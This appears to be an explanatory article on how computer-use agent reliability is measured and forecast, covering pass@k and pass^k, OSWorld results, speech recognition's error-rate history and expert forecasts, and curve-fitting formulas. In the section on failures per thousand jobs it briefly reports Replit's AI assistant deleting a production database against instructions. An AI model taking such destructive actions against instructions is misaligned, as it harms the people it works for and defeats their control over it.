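# Progress curves for computer-use agents and forecasts of their reliability in production

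## What would it mean for a software-operating agent to be reliable in production?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out instructions given in ordinary language by operating software through the screen, mouse, keyboard or command line. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples, and OpenClaw is an open-source one. Researchers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically scored tasks. Scores on the older benchmarks have risen steeply since 2024, but that trend alone doesn't show when agents will be able to do office work unsupervised.

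Reading off such a date requires a definition of reliability, and the field hasn't settled on one. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *New Paper*, a blog post about their research at Princeton, that the AI industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability and even a good definition of it. An ordinary office job is a good starting point for defining it.

### An expense claim, step by step

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, formally defines the basic loop that a computer-use agent follows. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, sometimes with a structured text list of the buttons and fields on the screen. It outputs an action as a line of code, such as a click at a given pixel or a key combination. The computer executes the action, and the agent receives a new screenshot. Each round of observing and acting is a step, although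 some agents pack several clicks or commands into one step. The loop ends when the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or reaches the step limit (15 in the original experiments). A script written for that task then checks the machine's files, settings and open windows and assigns a score.

Real office work needs far more than 15 steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 longer workflows, including an expense claim for a trip to the NeurIPS conference and a talk at Stanford. The agent starts with the reimbursement policy open in a word processor and browser tabs for an inbox, a bank account and the expense system. By step 9 it has scrolled to the account code for each type of expense. Around step 100 it opens two Airbnb receipts. One lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes as well as the total of $2,353.99,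 which is the amount the agent has to copy. At step 139 the agent opens an old expense report, the only place where the employee number and cost centre appear. At step 249 it filters the bank transactions to match charges against receipts, and at step 274 it runs a short Python program that builds three attachments. At step 492 it submits the claim, with five expense lines, and the system issues a report number.

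The job looked done at a glance, but the scoring script gave it 0.76 because the location for the daily allowance was slightly off and a few images were missing from the attachments.

That 0.76 is a partial score, the share of a task's checkpoints that the final state meets. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have about 27 checkpoints on average. The completion rate is the share of attempts that end in the required final state, with no partial credit, so this attempt counts as a failure. Partial scores help researchers distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that made little or no progress. The completion rate is the more natural measure for unattended work, because a person has to deal with any claim that the accounts department sends back.

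Outside a benchmark there is no scoring script, so the agent or a person must do any checking. *OSWorld 2.0*'s expense claim also appears in *CUAWright* (2026), where a different agent read the review page before finishing. The page showed the expenses as running from 2 December to 21 November. The agent found that the application was sorting dates as text, recorded this as a display defect and correctly left the claim alone, since changing it would have introduced an error.

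### Completion rate, pass@k and pass^k

A benchmark score of 80% normally means that the agent reached the required final state in 80% of attempts, averaged over many different tasks. Agents with the same average can behave very differently on any single task. To measure that behaviour, researchers run the same task repeatedly and compute one of two quantities with confusingly similar names.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted the measure from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues to grade Codex, a code-writing model. It suits programming because automatic tests can identify a working program among the failed attempts. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

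Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, where an agent that solves a task only once in ten tries would fail nine of ten customers. Pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary completion rate when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

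To estimate them, a tester runs a task n times and counts the successes, s. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Then, for that task,

pass^k = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

and the tester averages the results over all tasks. The first formula is the fraction of k-sized groups of runs that contain only successes. The second takes the fraction that contain only failures and subtracts it from one.

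Estimating pass^8, the chance that an agent succeeds eight times in a row, takes many runs, and ten are too few. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten, and estimates its pass^8 at 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to pick eight of those runs avoids both failures. But if the agent has an independent 80% chance of success on every run, its true pass^8 is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. The formula is still correct on average, because some batches of ten will contain nine or ten successes and give estimates of 20% or 100%, and over many batches the estimates average out to 17%.

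### Two agents with the same score

Suppose agents A and B both average 80% on a benchmark. A always completes the same 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest, while B has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt, independent of earlier attempts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average completion rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@10 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| pass^10 | 80% | about 11% |

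Repeating a task doesn't change A's result. B has a 10.7% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of succeeding ten times in a row and about a one in ten million chance of failing ten times in a row.

Agent A fails on the same kinds of jobs each time, so a company can identify them by trying each kind a few times, then send them to its staff. The agent handles the other 80% without errors. Agent B usually succeeds at every kind of job but may fail on any given one, so the company has to check all of its output. For something like an expense claim, the checking may use up much of the time that the agent saved.

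To benefit from B's near-perfect pass@10, an employer would have to let it try each expense claim ten times and keep a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues pointed out that pass@k assumes an oracle that identifies the correct attempt, but expense claims come with no automatic tests to do this. Attempts also change the live system, so ten of them could leave ten claims in it. Xie and colleagues could restore a virtual machine from a saved snapshot after every run, but an employer's live expense system has no equivalent.

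The contrast between A and B is oversimplified. A company can keep A away from the jobs it fails only if someone can recognise those jobs beforehand. A person can easily pick out claims in a foreign currency, but would discover a misleading receipt only by processing the claim. And B would be much easier to use if its stated confidence were lower on the runs that went wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this as discrimination, the chance that a successful run has a higher confidence score than a failed one. With good discrimination, a company could send doubtful runs to a person even if it could not sort the jobs in advance.

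Real agents are mixtures of A and B. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) divides tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs, and never. The middle group can be large. One strong agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% all ten times.

### From test tasks to real jobs

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use "reliability" to mean success on every repeat of a task. Deployers need a broader definition. Production reliability is the share of real jobs, in the deployer's own mix of work, that an agent completes correctly and unattended over time.

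Pass^k does not measure an agent's chance of handling a run of different tasks correctly, although people often read it that way. If eight employees in a row bring different claims, and the claims resemble the benchmark's tasks and arrive in random order, agents A and B each have an 80% chance of getting any one claim right and a 17% chance of getting all eight right. The advantage of A's repeatability is that it gives people a chance to address the failures.

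Production reliability can depend more on the mix of tasks than on the choice of agent. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the automation company UiPath, tested five models of that year. The models succeeded on 67–85% of simple interactions, such as picking a date from a calendar, and on 9–19% of complex workflows, some of them in imitations of business systems. An agent that completes 80% of simple tasks and 15% of complex ones would complete 73.5% of all tasks in an office where 90% are simple, but 21.5% in an office where 10% are simple.

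"Correctly" covers more than the final state. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can leave their test database in the correct state and still have broken the rules, for instance by processing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed. "Unattended" matters because no reviewer is there to catch mistakes before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a decent assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. They also recommend repeating evaluations over time, because companies migrate databases and change data formats, and an unchanged agent may then fail tests it once passed.

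### Failures per thousand jobs

Failures per thousand jobs are a better guide to what a deployment will be like than the success rate, because people have to find, fix and apologise for failures. Success rates of 90%, 99% and 99.9% mean 100, 10 and 1 failures per thousand jobs. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 9 for the move from 90% to 99%, but each move removes nine out of every ten remaining failures.

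A success rate can also be expressed as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rate of 80% is odds of 4, 90% is 9, 99% is 99 and 99.9% is 999. Odds suit progress curves because they can keep multiplying when the percentage is so high that it seems to have no room left to improve.

How many failures per thousand a company can tolerate depends on the job, and in good part on how bad each failure is. A missing receipt image can be fixed with an email, but a payment to the wrong account may lose the whole sum. When Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database against instructions, an incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, its average success rate was irrelevant. An agent can also cause harm while making progress on its job. *OSWorld 2.0* describes how an agent might push a software project to a shared repository, as asked, and expose a secret access key in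 one of the project's files.

Rabanser and colleagues use a standard formula from risk analysis, multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity. They weight violations 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium and high severity. The formula is sensible, but the weights seem far too close together for office work. If one agent omits a receipt image in ten jobs per thousand and another sends money to the wrong account in one job per thousand, their weighted totals are 2.5 and 1. The second agent is therefore rated safer, and few finance departments would agree. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. A deployer would benefit from separately counting the failures it cannot undo.

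### The forecasting problem

Forecasters want to predict production reliability on long tasks, but there is hardly any past data on it. The scores they have are from short test tasks, and most are averages that don't measure repeatability. Even the research on repeated runs started with short tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that tasks in *τ-bench* take minutes and that the benchmark's designers did not study the effect of task length. Scores can be much lower on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of the original *OSWorld*, whose median task takes a person about two minutes, but at best 20.6% on the new workflows, whose median is about 1.6 hours. A forecaster therefore has to extend the short-task curve into the future and also convert it into a success rate for long, varied, unsupervised jobs. A close fit to past scores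 helps only with extending the curve.

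## How did speech recognition's error rate fall, and when did people come to rely on it?

Computer-use agents are too new for anyone to know how rising test scores turn into everyday reliance, so forecasters look for precedents, and speech recognition is the best documented. Researchers tested transcription software on recorded phone calls for more than twenty years, while companies sold speech products and experts put their forecasts on record. The error rate on those calls fell by a factor of eight between 1995 and 2017, but it stalled in the 2000s, which persuaded some observers that progress was over. Use of the technology followed the error rate only loosely.

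### Counting wrong words

The standard measure of speech recognition errors is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the software's transcript with a correct one, counts the words that the software substituted, deleted or inserted, and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "we can meet up at the office on Tuesday morning" and the software writes "we can meet at the office on a Thursday morning", it has dropped "up", added "a" and replaced "Tuesday" with "Thursday". Three errors in a ten-word sentence make a word error rate of 30%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%.

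The essay *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* separates word errors from semantic errors, where the software gets the meaning of an utterance wrong, and argues that users mostly care about semantic errors. It points out that a word error rate of 5% means one wrong word in 20, or roughly one per English sentence. Word error rate is closer to a partial score on an agent benchmark than to a completion rate, because a transcript with 19 of 20 words right gets nearly full credit even if the wrong word is the day of a meeting.

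### The Switchboard record

The longest series of scores comes from Switchboard, a collection of phone conversations between strangers on an assigned topic. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the research, and the US standards institute NIST supplied test sets and scoring rules. The Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test set became the usual benchmark. It is small, with 40 speakers, 2.1 hours of audio and about 21,400 words.

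Most of the older figures below come from a review of earlier results in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). The two roughest come from a 1995 paper by Philippe Jeanrenaud and colleagues, quoted in Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016).

| Date | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | Typical systems | about 70% |
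| 1995 | Jeanrenaud and colleagues | about 50% |
| 1995 | IBM | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| By early 2015 | Several groups, with deep neural networks | 12–14% |
| May 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | 6.2% |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |

Speech recognition's error rate more than halved in the five years to 2000. It fell by only about a fifth over the next four years, then barely changed until neural networks came into use. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a "mid-2000s plateau of around 15%". The rate then started falling again, and it dropped by more than a third between May 2015 and August 2017.

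The table mixes results from different recordings, which matters most for interpreting the plateau. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that one of the team's newer models had an error rate of 7.2% on the standard Switchboard test and 10.1% on recordings from the 2004 evaluation. If older software also made more errors on the 2004 recordings, then IBM's 15.2% that year was a bigger improvement on Cambridge's 19.3% than it looks. The slowdown would then have begun later and been more severe than the table suggests.

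Recognisers of the 1990s and 2000s combined two statistical models. An acoustic model scored how well each short slice of sound matched each of several thousand speech sounds, using mixtures of bell curves that researchers fitted to recorded examples. A language model scored how likely words were to follow one another. *Rest in Peas* (Fortner, 2010), an essay announcing the death of speech recognition, gives the example of "serve as the inspiration", which is ten times as likely as the similar-sounding "serve as the installation". More text and faster computers improved both models for years, but the gains eventually stopped.

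Deep neural networks ended the plateau. In 2011 Frank Seide and three colleagues showed large gains from using a deep network as the acoustic model in place of the bell curves. By 2015, according to Saon and colleagues, many groups could reach error rates of 12–14% with much simpler systems than IBM's 2004 winner. They guessed that the old models had stopped improving because sorting speech into more than about 10,000 sound categories brought no benefit. This may be because the bell curves needed separate data for each category, whereas a network shares much of what it learns between them. Xiong and colleagues credit the networks' ability to use a wider stretch of sound and, in language models, an unlimited history of earlier words.

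The improvements in the later rows came without a second breakthrough on the scale of 2011. IBM went from 9.3% to 8.0% in 2015, mostly by improving its language models. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes a September 2016 system that combined several networks to reach a 6.2% error rate, compared with 6.9% for the best single network. These were laboratory systems tuned for one test, and a company selling transcription would have had to decide whether the extra networks were worth the additional computing.

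### How accurate is a person?

For years researchers cited 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. So when software approached 6%, researchers had no reliable human error rate to compare it with.

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) measured the human error rate using a vendor that already transcribed recordings for Microsoft every week. One week, Microsoft's researchers added the NIST test recordings to the batch without telling the vendor. As usual, one transcriber worked from scratch and a second listened again and made corrections. Both transcribers heard the same short clips as the software, from one side of the conversation at a time. The researchers tested both Switchboard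 and CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives.

Saon and colleagues at IBM thought the resulting human error rate of 5.9% looked high, so they ran their own measurement with Appen, a transcription company that knew about the experiment. Three transcribers, picked for their past work, learned the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each listened to the audio three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of it. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked all three transcripts. IBM reported the error rate of the best checked transcript as human performance.

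| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, routine work | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system, October 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Microsoft's system, August 2017 | 5.1% | not reported |

Microsoft's 2016 claim of parity meets the standard the company set, but the phrase "edges past" the human benchmark, in the paper's abstract, is too strong. The gap on Switchboard was 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 words out of 21,400, and Stolcke and Droppo report that standard significance tests showed no difference between the two error rates.

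IBM then measured a lower human error rate than Microsoft had, for different reasons on the two sets of calls. On Switchboard, IBM's transcribers did about as well before checking as Microsoft's vendor had. Checking lowered each transcriber's error rate by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and IBM then used the best of the three. Stolcke and Droppo point out that IBM chose that transcriber by score on the test itself, which makes human performance look slightly better than it was. On CallHome, the gap between the two companies' transcribers was far larger, even before checking. Microsoft's transcribers left out many more short words, dropping "I" 73 times, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber. IBM's team could hear the whole conversation, which probably helped them with unfamiliar words and ways of speaking.

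More effort would presumably push the human error rate lower still. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which publishes the Switchboard recordings, found that transcribers of similar calls disagreed with each other on 4.1–4.5% of words when they worked very carefully and on 9.6% when they worked quickly. Stolcke and Droppo ask how much effort the human benchmark should allow, since one could always add more transcribers or let them confer.

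In August 2017 Microsoft accepted IBM's stricter figure of 5.1% for the human error rate and announced that its own system had matched it. The accompanying paper gives results only for Switchboard. On CallHome, IBM's system made about 50% more errors than its best human transcriber, and Saon and colleagues called parity there "a distant dream".

The same software therefore reached human level in 2016, in 2017 or not at all, depending on which people it was compared with and which calls it was tested on. Microsoft's bar is the right one for a company deciding whether to replace its transcription vendor, because it measures what the company currently pays for. Showing that machines hear as well as people requires meeting the stricter bar on more than one kind of call.

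IBM's team also suspected that the Switchboard test was too easy for software in particular, because 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by comparing results for the four new speakers and the familiar ones. Microsoft's system made 7.5% errors on the new speakers and 5.9% on the familiar ones, but human transcribers showed nearly the same gap, with 7.7% and 6.0%. The transcribers had never trained on anyone's voice, so the four new speakers were probably just harder to understand. This is a fair rebuttal, but four speakers are a very small sample.

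The software's errors looked like those of human transcribers. At a 2017 speech conference, Stolcke and Droppo set up a game in which visitors saw two faulty transcripts of the same utterance and had to pick the human one. They chose correctly in 188 of 353 tries, or 53%, barely better than chance. The one clear difference was that the software often wrote "uh-huh" for "uh". People rarely confuse the two, since a speaker says "uh" to keep talking and a listener says "uh-huh" to let the other person continue.

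### Each kind of speech had its own curve

Software reached low error rates on other kinds of speech much earlier than on Switchboard. DARPA's tests moved from a small-vocabulary task to newspaper articles read aloud, then to broadcast news and then to phone conversations, each harder than the last. By 2016 software had matched people on newspaper text read aloud carefully.

At any one time, accuracy varied widely with the task and conditions. By Fortner's account, software in 2010 recognised digits spoken over the phone with close to 100% accuracy but got only about 80% of words right in open conversation. In December of that year, Pogue reported in *Talk to the Machine*, his *Scientific American* technology column, that dictation to his own computer was 99.9% accurate. He was one practised user with a good microphone, so the figure isn't comparable with a benchmark score. He also told readers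 not to try the same software on phone calls or interviews, because background noise or an accent was enough to spoil the results. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, had similarly warned that recognisers coped with careful speakers in quiet rooms but that even minor noise could severely degrade their performance.

Small changes in the recording could be just as damaging in 2016, the parity year. Microsoft's system assumed one speaker at each end of a phone call. On two CallHome calls, a second person joined in at one end. The system got 37.5% of the words wrong for one of these additional speakers and 64.7% for the other, compared with 11.0% for CallHome as a whole.

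Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?*, collected error rates for the years after the parity claims:

| Speech | Word error rate | Date of source |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube clips | 10–14% | 2022 |
| Podcasts with native speakers | 14–18% | 2020 |
| Non-native speakers, average across services | 32–59% | 2021 |
| People who report disordered speech | 78–89% | 2021 |

The figures come from different studies with different recordings, so small gaps between rows mean little. They are also at least four years old and shouldn't be taken for current performance. Several years after software had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard, commercial services still made two to three times as many errors on podcasts and far more on some groups of speakers. The Acoustical Society of America's *Why Don't Speech Recognition Systems Understand African American English?* describes research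 from Google, Stanford and the University of California into why the software fails speakers of African American English.

Beaver concludes that the parity claim held for an adult native speaker of US English with a good microphone, in ideal surroundings, on everyday topics. Microsoft's researchers themselves listed noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents and languages with little training data as unsolved in their 2017 announcement. Microsoft's project page, *Human Parity in Speech Recognition*, calls parity "a moving target" because the task keeps widening.

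### What forecasters expected

Speech researchers left an unusually good record of their expectations. Every six years from 1997, Roger Moore of the University of Sheffield asked attendees of a leading speech workshop to predict the year in which each of a list of possible events would happen, or to answer "never". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports the results of five of these surveys. The table gives the median answers for some of the events.

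| Event | Asked in 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equals the average human transcriber's | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Over half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Most phone menus accept more speech than digits | 2002 | 2008 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
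| Booking flights by voice over the phone is the norm | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
| Courts and parliaments transcribe automatically | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |

The experts grew more pessimistic about accuracy as the plateau wore on. In the 2009 survey, two years before neural network results restarted progress, they forecast human-level accuracy for 2035, the latest date in any of the surveys. If Microsoft's 2016 result on Switchboard counts, that forecast was 19 years too late, and the oldest one, from 1997, came closest. But the survey question doesn't specify a kind of speech, and in 2021 the median respondent still put human-level accuracy nine years away, so the field evidently didn't think the Switchboard result had reached that level. Only 21 people answered the 2021 survey, compared with 127 in 2009.

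Many of the experts also doubted that the methods would change. In 2003, 41% of respondents said most recognisers would never stop using hidden Markov models, the statistical framework behind nearly all recognisers at the time, and 47% said the same of language models that count short word sequences. In 2021, nobody gave either answer. One commenter on the Language Log post recalled being "almost laughed out of the room" in 1996 when he told a speech company at a job interview that he wanted to work on neural networks.

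Forecasts of use, by contrast, were too optimistic. The predicted dates for dictation, phone menus and flight booking kept moving later, often by about as many years as had passed since the last survey. Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, noticed that answers in both early surveys clustered about ten years ahead. One respondent in 1997 answered every question with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for the next 25. The workshop's organisers found the 1997 results discouraging and left them unpublished for eight years because they feared what funding agencies would think.

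Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had founded one of the first speech recognition companies, was even more optimistic. He predicted that by 2009 people would produce most text through continuous dictation, and that translating telephones would arrive in the 2000s. Respondents in 2021 expected the first in 2050 and the second in 2034.

Fortner's 2010 essay is the clearest case of someone assuming that a plateau would continue. He wrote that accuracy had levelled off at around 80% in 2001, that more data and computing power no longer helped, and that the approach of the past two decades had reached a dead end. Part of his evidence was that DARPA had moved its money elsewhere, NIST had stopped testing conversational speech, and no speech project at Microsoft Research still aimed at human-level recognition. He got some details wrong, since IBM's 15.2% error rate in 2004 was a real improvement on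 80% accuracy. He otherwise described the existing methods fairly, and the 2009 survey respondents would have recognised his pessimism.

He wrongly inferred from the failure of one statistical method that the next advance would need software that understood language. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum had reasoned the same way in the 1980s. He expected automatic transcription of conversation to take forty or fifty years because it would have to build on grammatical analysis, and in 2016 he admitted on Language Log that engineers had managed it without any. They had used a different statistical model and a great deal of data. Even Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, said in Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy* that he wouldn't have thought the result possible even five years earlier.

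The best forecast of accuracy came from people who extended the curve after the error rate had started falling again. In May 2015, when the error rate on Switchboard was 8.0%, Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past trends and expected systems to reach human accuracy "within the next decade". They were using a doubtful estimate of 4% for human error. It took a little over two years for systems to reach the 5.1% human error rate that IBM itself later measured. Saon and colleagues were extrapolating a short distance on one benchmark, with a method that was still yielding gains, an advantage nobody had in 2009.

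### What made it usable

Companies began selling speech recognition products long before error rates were low. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first commercial program to take dictation at normal speed, appeared in April 1997, and IBM's ViaVoice followed in June. The best published error rate on phone conversations was then somewhere between 19% and 43%. Dictation was an easier problem, and early buyers helped the software by reading a 45-minute script aloud so that it could learn their voice, speaking into a microphone close to the mouth, and saying "comma" and "period" for punctuation. They also watched the text appear on the screen and, knowing what they had said, could correct any mistakes.

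Phone menus had no such reviewer, so they relied on a narrow vocabulary. A system that only has to recognize a digit or the name of a city has few ways to go wrong, and when it does, the caller can repeat the word, press a key or wait for a person. Moore records that participants at the 1997 workshop thought speech menus were especially likely to spread because they cut costs. Callers had not asked for the menus, and participants foresaw that they might not get a choice.

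By 2010 Pogue could list uses of speech recognition in customer hotlines, airline reservation systems, cash machines and the voice controls in Ford, BMW and Mercedes cars. He thought most users would have preferred something else, and called it "plan B" for companies that didn't want to pay staff, for people whose disabilities kept them from typing, and for anyone struggling with a small on-screen keyboard. How well it had to work depended on what alternative they had.

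Phones changed which errors mattered. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead*, a reply to Fortner, argued that he had overlooked the technology's spread on phones, where long dictation mattered less, after it had failed to find a place on the desktop. A user whose voice search is garbled loses a few seconds and tries again. Another reply, Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, attributed most of the technology's perceived limits to false assumptions and wrong uses. Apple launched its assistant Siri in 2011, and smart speakers became popular after 2015, which Moore and Marxer call a surprise.

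Each new use also brought requirements that word error rate doesn't measure. KDnuggets' *The Evolution of Speech Recognition Metrics* (2022) describes how voice search worked well enough with plain spoken words, while an assistant setting an alarm had to turn "eight thirty-seven am" into 8:37. Punctuation hardly matters in a search query, but long dictation and conversation needed it added automatically because a page of text is unreadable without it.

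Beaver argues that a speech recogniser's error rate can be a poor guide to whether a product works. An assistant that mishears 15% of words can still work well if the errors fall on words like "a" and "uh" or if software corrects them afterwards, but one that mishears only 1% will fail if that 1% includes the words the task depends on. In 2022 his company used automatic transcripts to take notes on its video calls, and they ranged from very good to unusable, depending on who was speaking and about what.

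People didn't necessarily use speech recognition once they had it, either. Pogue mentions that Microsoft Windows came with speech recognition built in, so by 2010 the survey's event about dictation on new PCs had arguably happened already. Yet respondents in 2015 still placed it a year in the future. They may not have noticed, because so few people dictated. In the year of Microsoft's parity claim, *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore, Li and Liao, 2016) reported a survey of the general public in which most users still preferred typing to talking. The main reasons they gave were accuracy, privacy and the need to be online.

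Automatic transcription of courts, public inquiries and parliaments is the event in Moore's surveys closest to unattended professional work. These settings have many speakers and an open vocabulary, and a wrong word can matter a great deal. In 2021, five years after software matched a professional vendor on Switchboard, the median respondent expected this to happen in 2030.

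## How is a curve fitted to past error rates and extended into the future?

To fit a curve, a forecaster chooses a formula with two or three adjustable numbers and finds the values that bring it closest to past scores. To extend the curve, the forecaster puts a later date into the same formula. Choosing the formula is harder than doing the arithmetic, because formulas that fit the past about equally well can give error rates that differ several-fold a few years later.

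### Four formulas

The simplest assumption is that errors halve at a fixed interval:

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(−t/h)

The error rate after time t is E₀ × (1/2)^(t/h), where E₀ is the starting error rate and h is the time it takes to halve. If the error rate starts at 20% and halves every year, it falls to 10% after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three. The logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line, so forecasters usually plot the logarithms of past error rates and find the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. The formula assumes that getting from 2% to 1% takes the same time as getting from 20% to 10%.

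An S-curve makes the odds of success grow by a fixed factor instead, so that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

Here p is the success rate, a sets the starting point and b sets the speed. An agent that starts at 20% and doubles its odds of success every year reaches 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94% over the next six years. The yearly gains shrink from a peak of 17 points to 5, which looks like a slowdown even though the odds keep doubling. Once errors are rare, doubling the odds almost halves the error rate, so the S-curve and the exponential are nearly the same. They differ mainly at the start, where the S-curve allows for a slow period when hardly anything works.

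A power law relates errors to what goes into a system, such as training data or computing power, and leaves out the date:

E(N) = k × N^(−b)

In a power law, the error rate is proportional to N^(−b), where N is the amount of data or computing, so every tenfold increase in N multiplies the error rate by 10^(−b). To predict when the error rate will reach a given level, a forecaster also has to predict how fast N will grow. If N grows by a constant factor each year, the error rate falls exponentially over time.

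Any of these formulas can have a floor, a constant c added to a part that shrinks:

E = c + (the part that shrinks)

The floor is the error that remains however far progress along the curve continues. For success rates it appears as a ceiling below 100%.

### Speech errors and training data

The power law is well documented in speech recognition. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes a neural network from the Chinese company Baidu that turned sound directly into letters. Baidu trained the same network on random samples of its English recordings and measured the word error rate.

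| Hours of training speech | Error rate, ordinary recordings | Error rate, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

On ordinary recordings, errors fell by 53% as the data grew from 120 to 1,200 hours and by 39% from 1,200 to 12,000. The developers called this a power law, with errors falling by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data, but that figure matches only the second increase, and a pure power law would give the same percentage fall both times. A power law that levels off at an error rate of 5.6% passes within 0.1 percentage points of all five results. Extended to 120,000 hours, it gives an error rate of 6.6%, compared with 5.2% if errors fell by another 39%.

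The curve probably flattened because the network stayed at 68 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Hestness, Narang and colleagues, also at Baidu, trained speech networks of several sizes for *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). One with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. When the researchers increased the network's size along with the data, they no longer saw a floor in the error rate. Errors, this time counted in letters, followed a power law with an exponent of −0.299 for two quite different network designs. With that exponent, halving the error rate takes about ten times as much data.

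Theory had suggested exponents of −0.5 or −1. Across speech, translation, language modelling and image recognition, Hestness and colleagues found values between −0.07 and −0.35, so a forecaster has to measure the exponent for each problem. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. The researchers thought most real applications probably have an error floor, partly because of wrongly labelled examples, but none of theirs had reached it. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used such curves to estimate that reaching its target error rates would take 33 times more data for speech recognition and 971 times more for language models that predict one character at a time.

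Later work extended the formula. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) treats error as a joint function of data and model size, so that error caused by too small a network isn't mistaken for a limit of the task. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) adds an error floor to an earlier joint formula from language modelling and tests it on 21 speech models trained on 134 to 23,000 hours of recordings.

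Fitted curves still don't always include a floor, a level the curve never falls below. *OWLS* (2025), on speech recognition and translation in many languages, includes one in its formula for the loss (the score that training is meant to reduce) but not in its formula for the word error rate. Omitting the floor matters little while errors are far above it, but it makes long projections too optimistic.

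### Why the floor matters

Suppose an agent's error rate in four successive periods is 20%, 12%, 8% and 6%. A constant 4% plus a part that halves each period (16, 8, 4, then 2 percentage points) fits these rates exactly. A pure exponential with a halving time of about 1.7 periods also fits them to within about a point.

| Period | Observed | 4% floor | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 18.9% |
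| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 6% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 7 | – | 4.1% | 1.1% |

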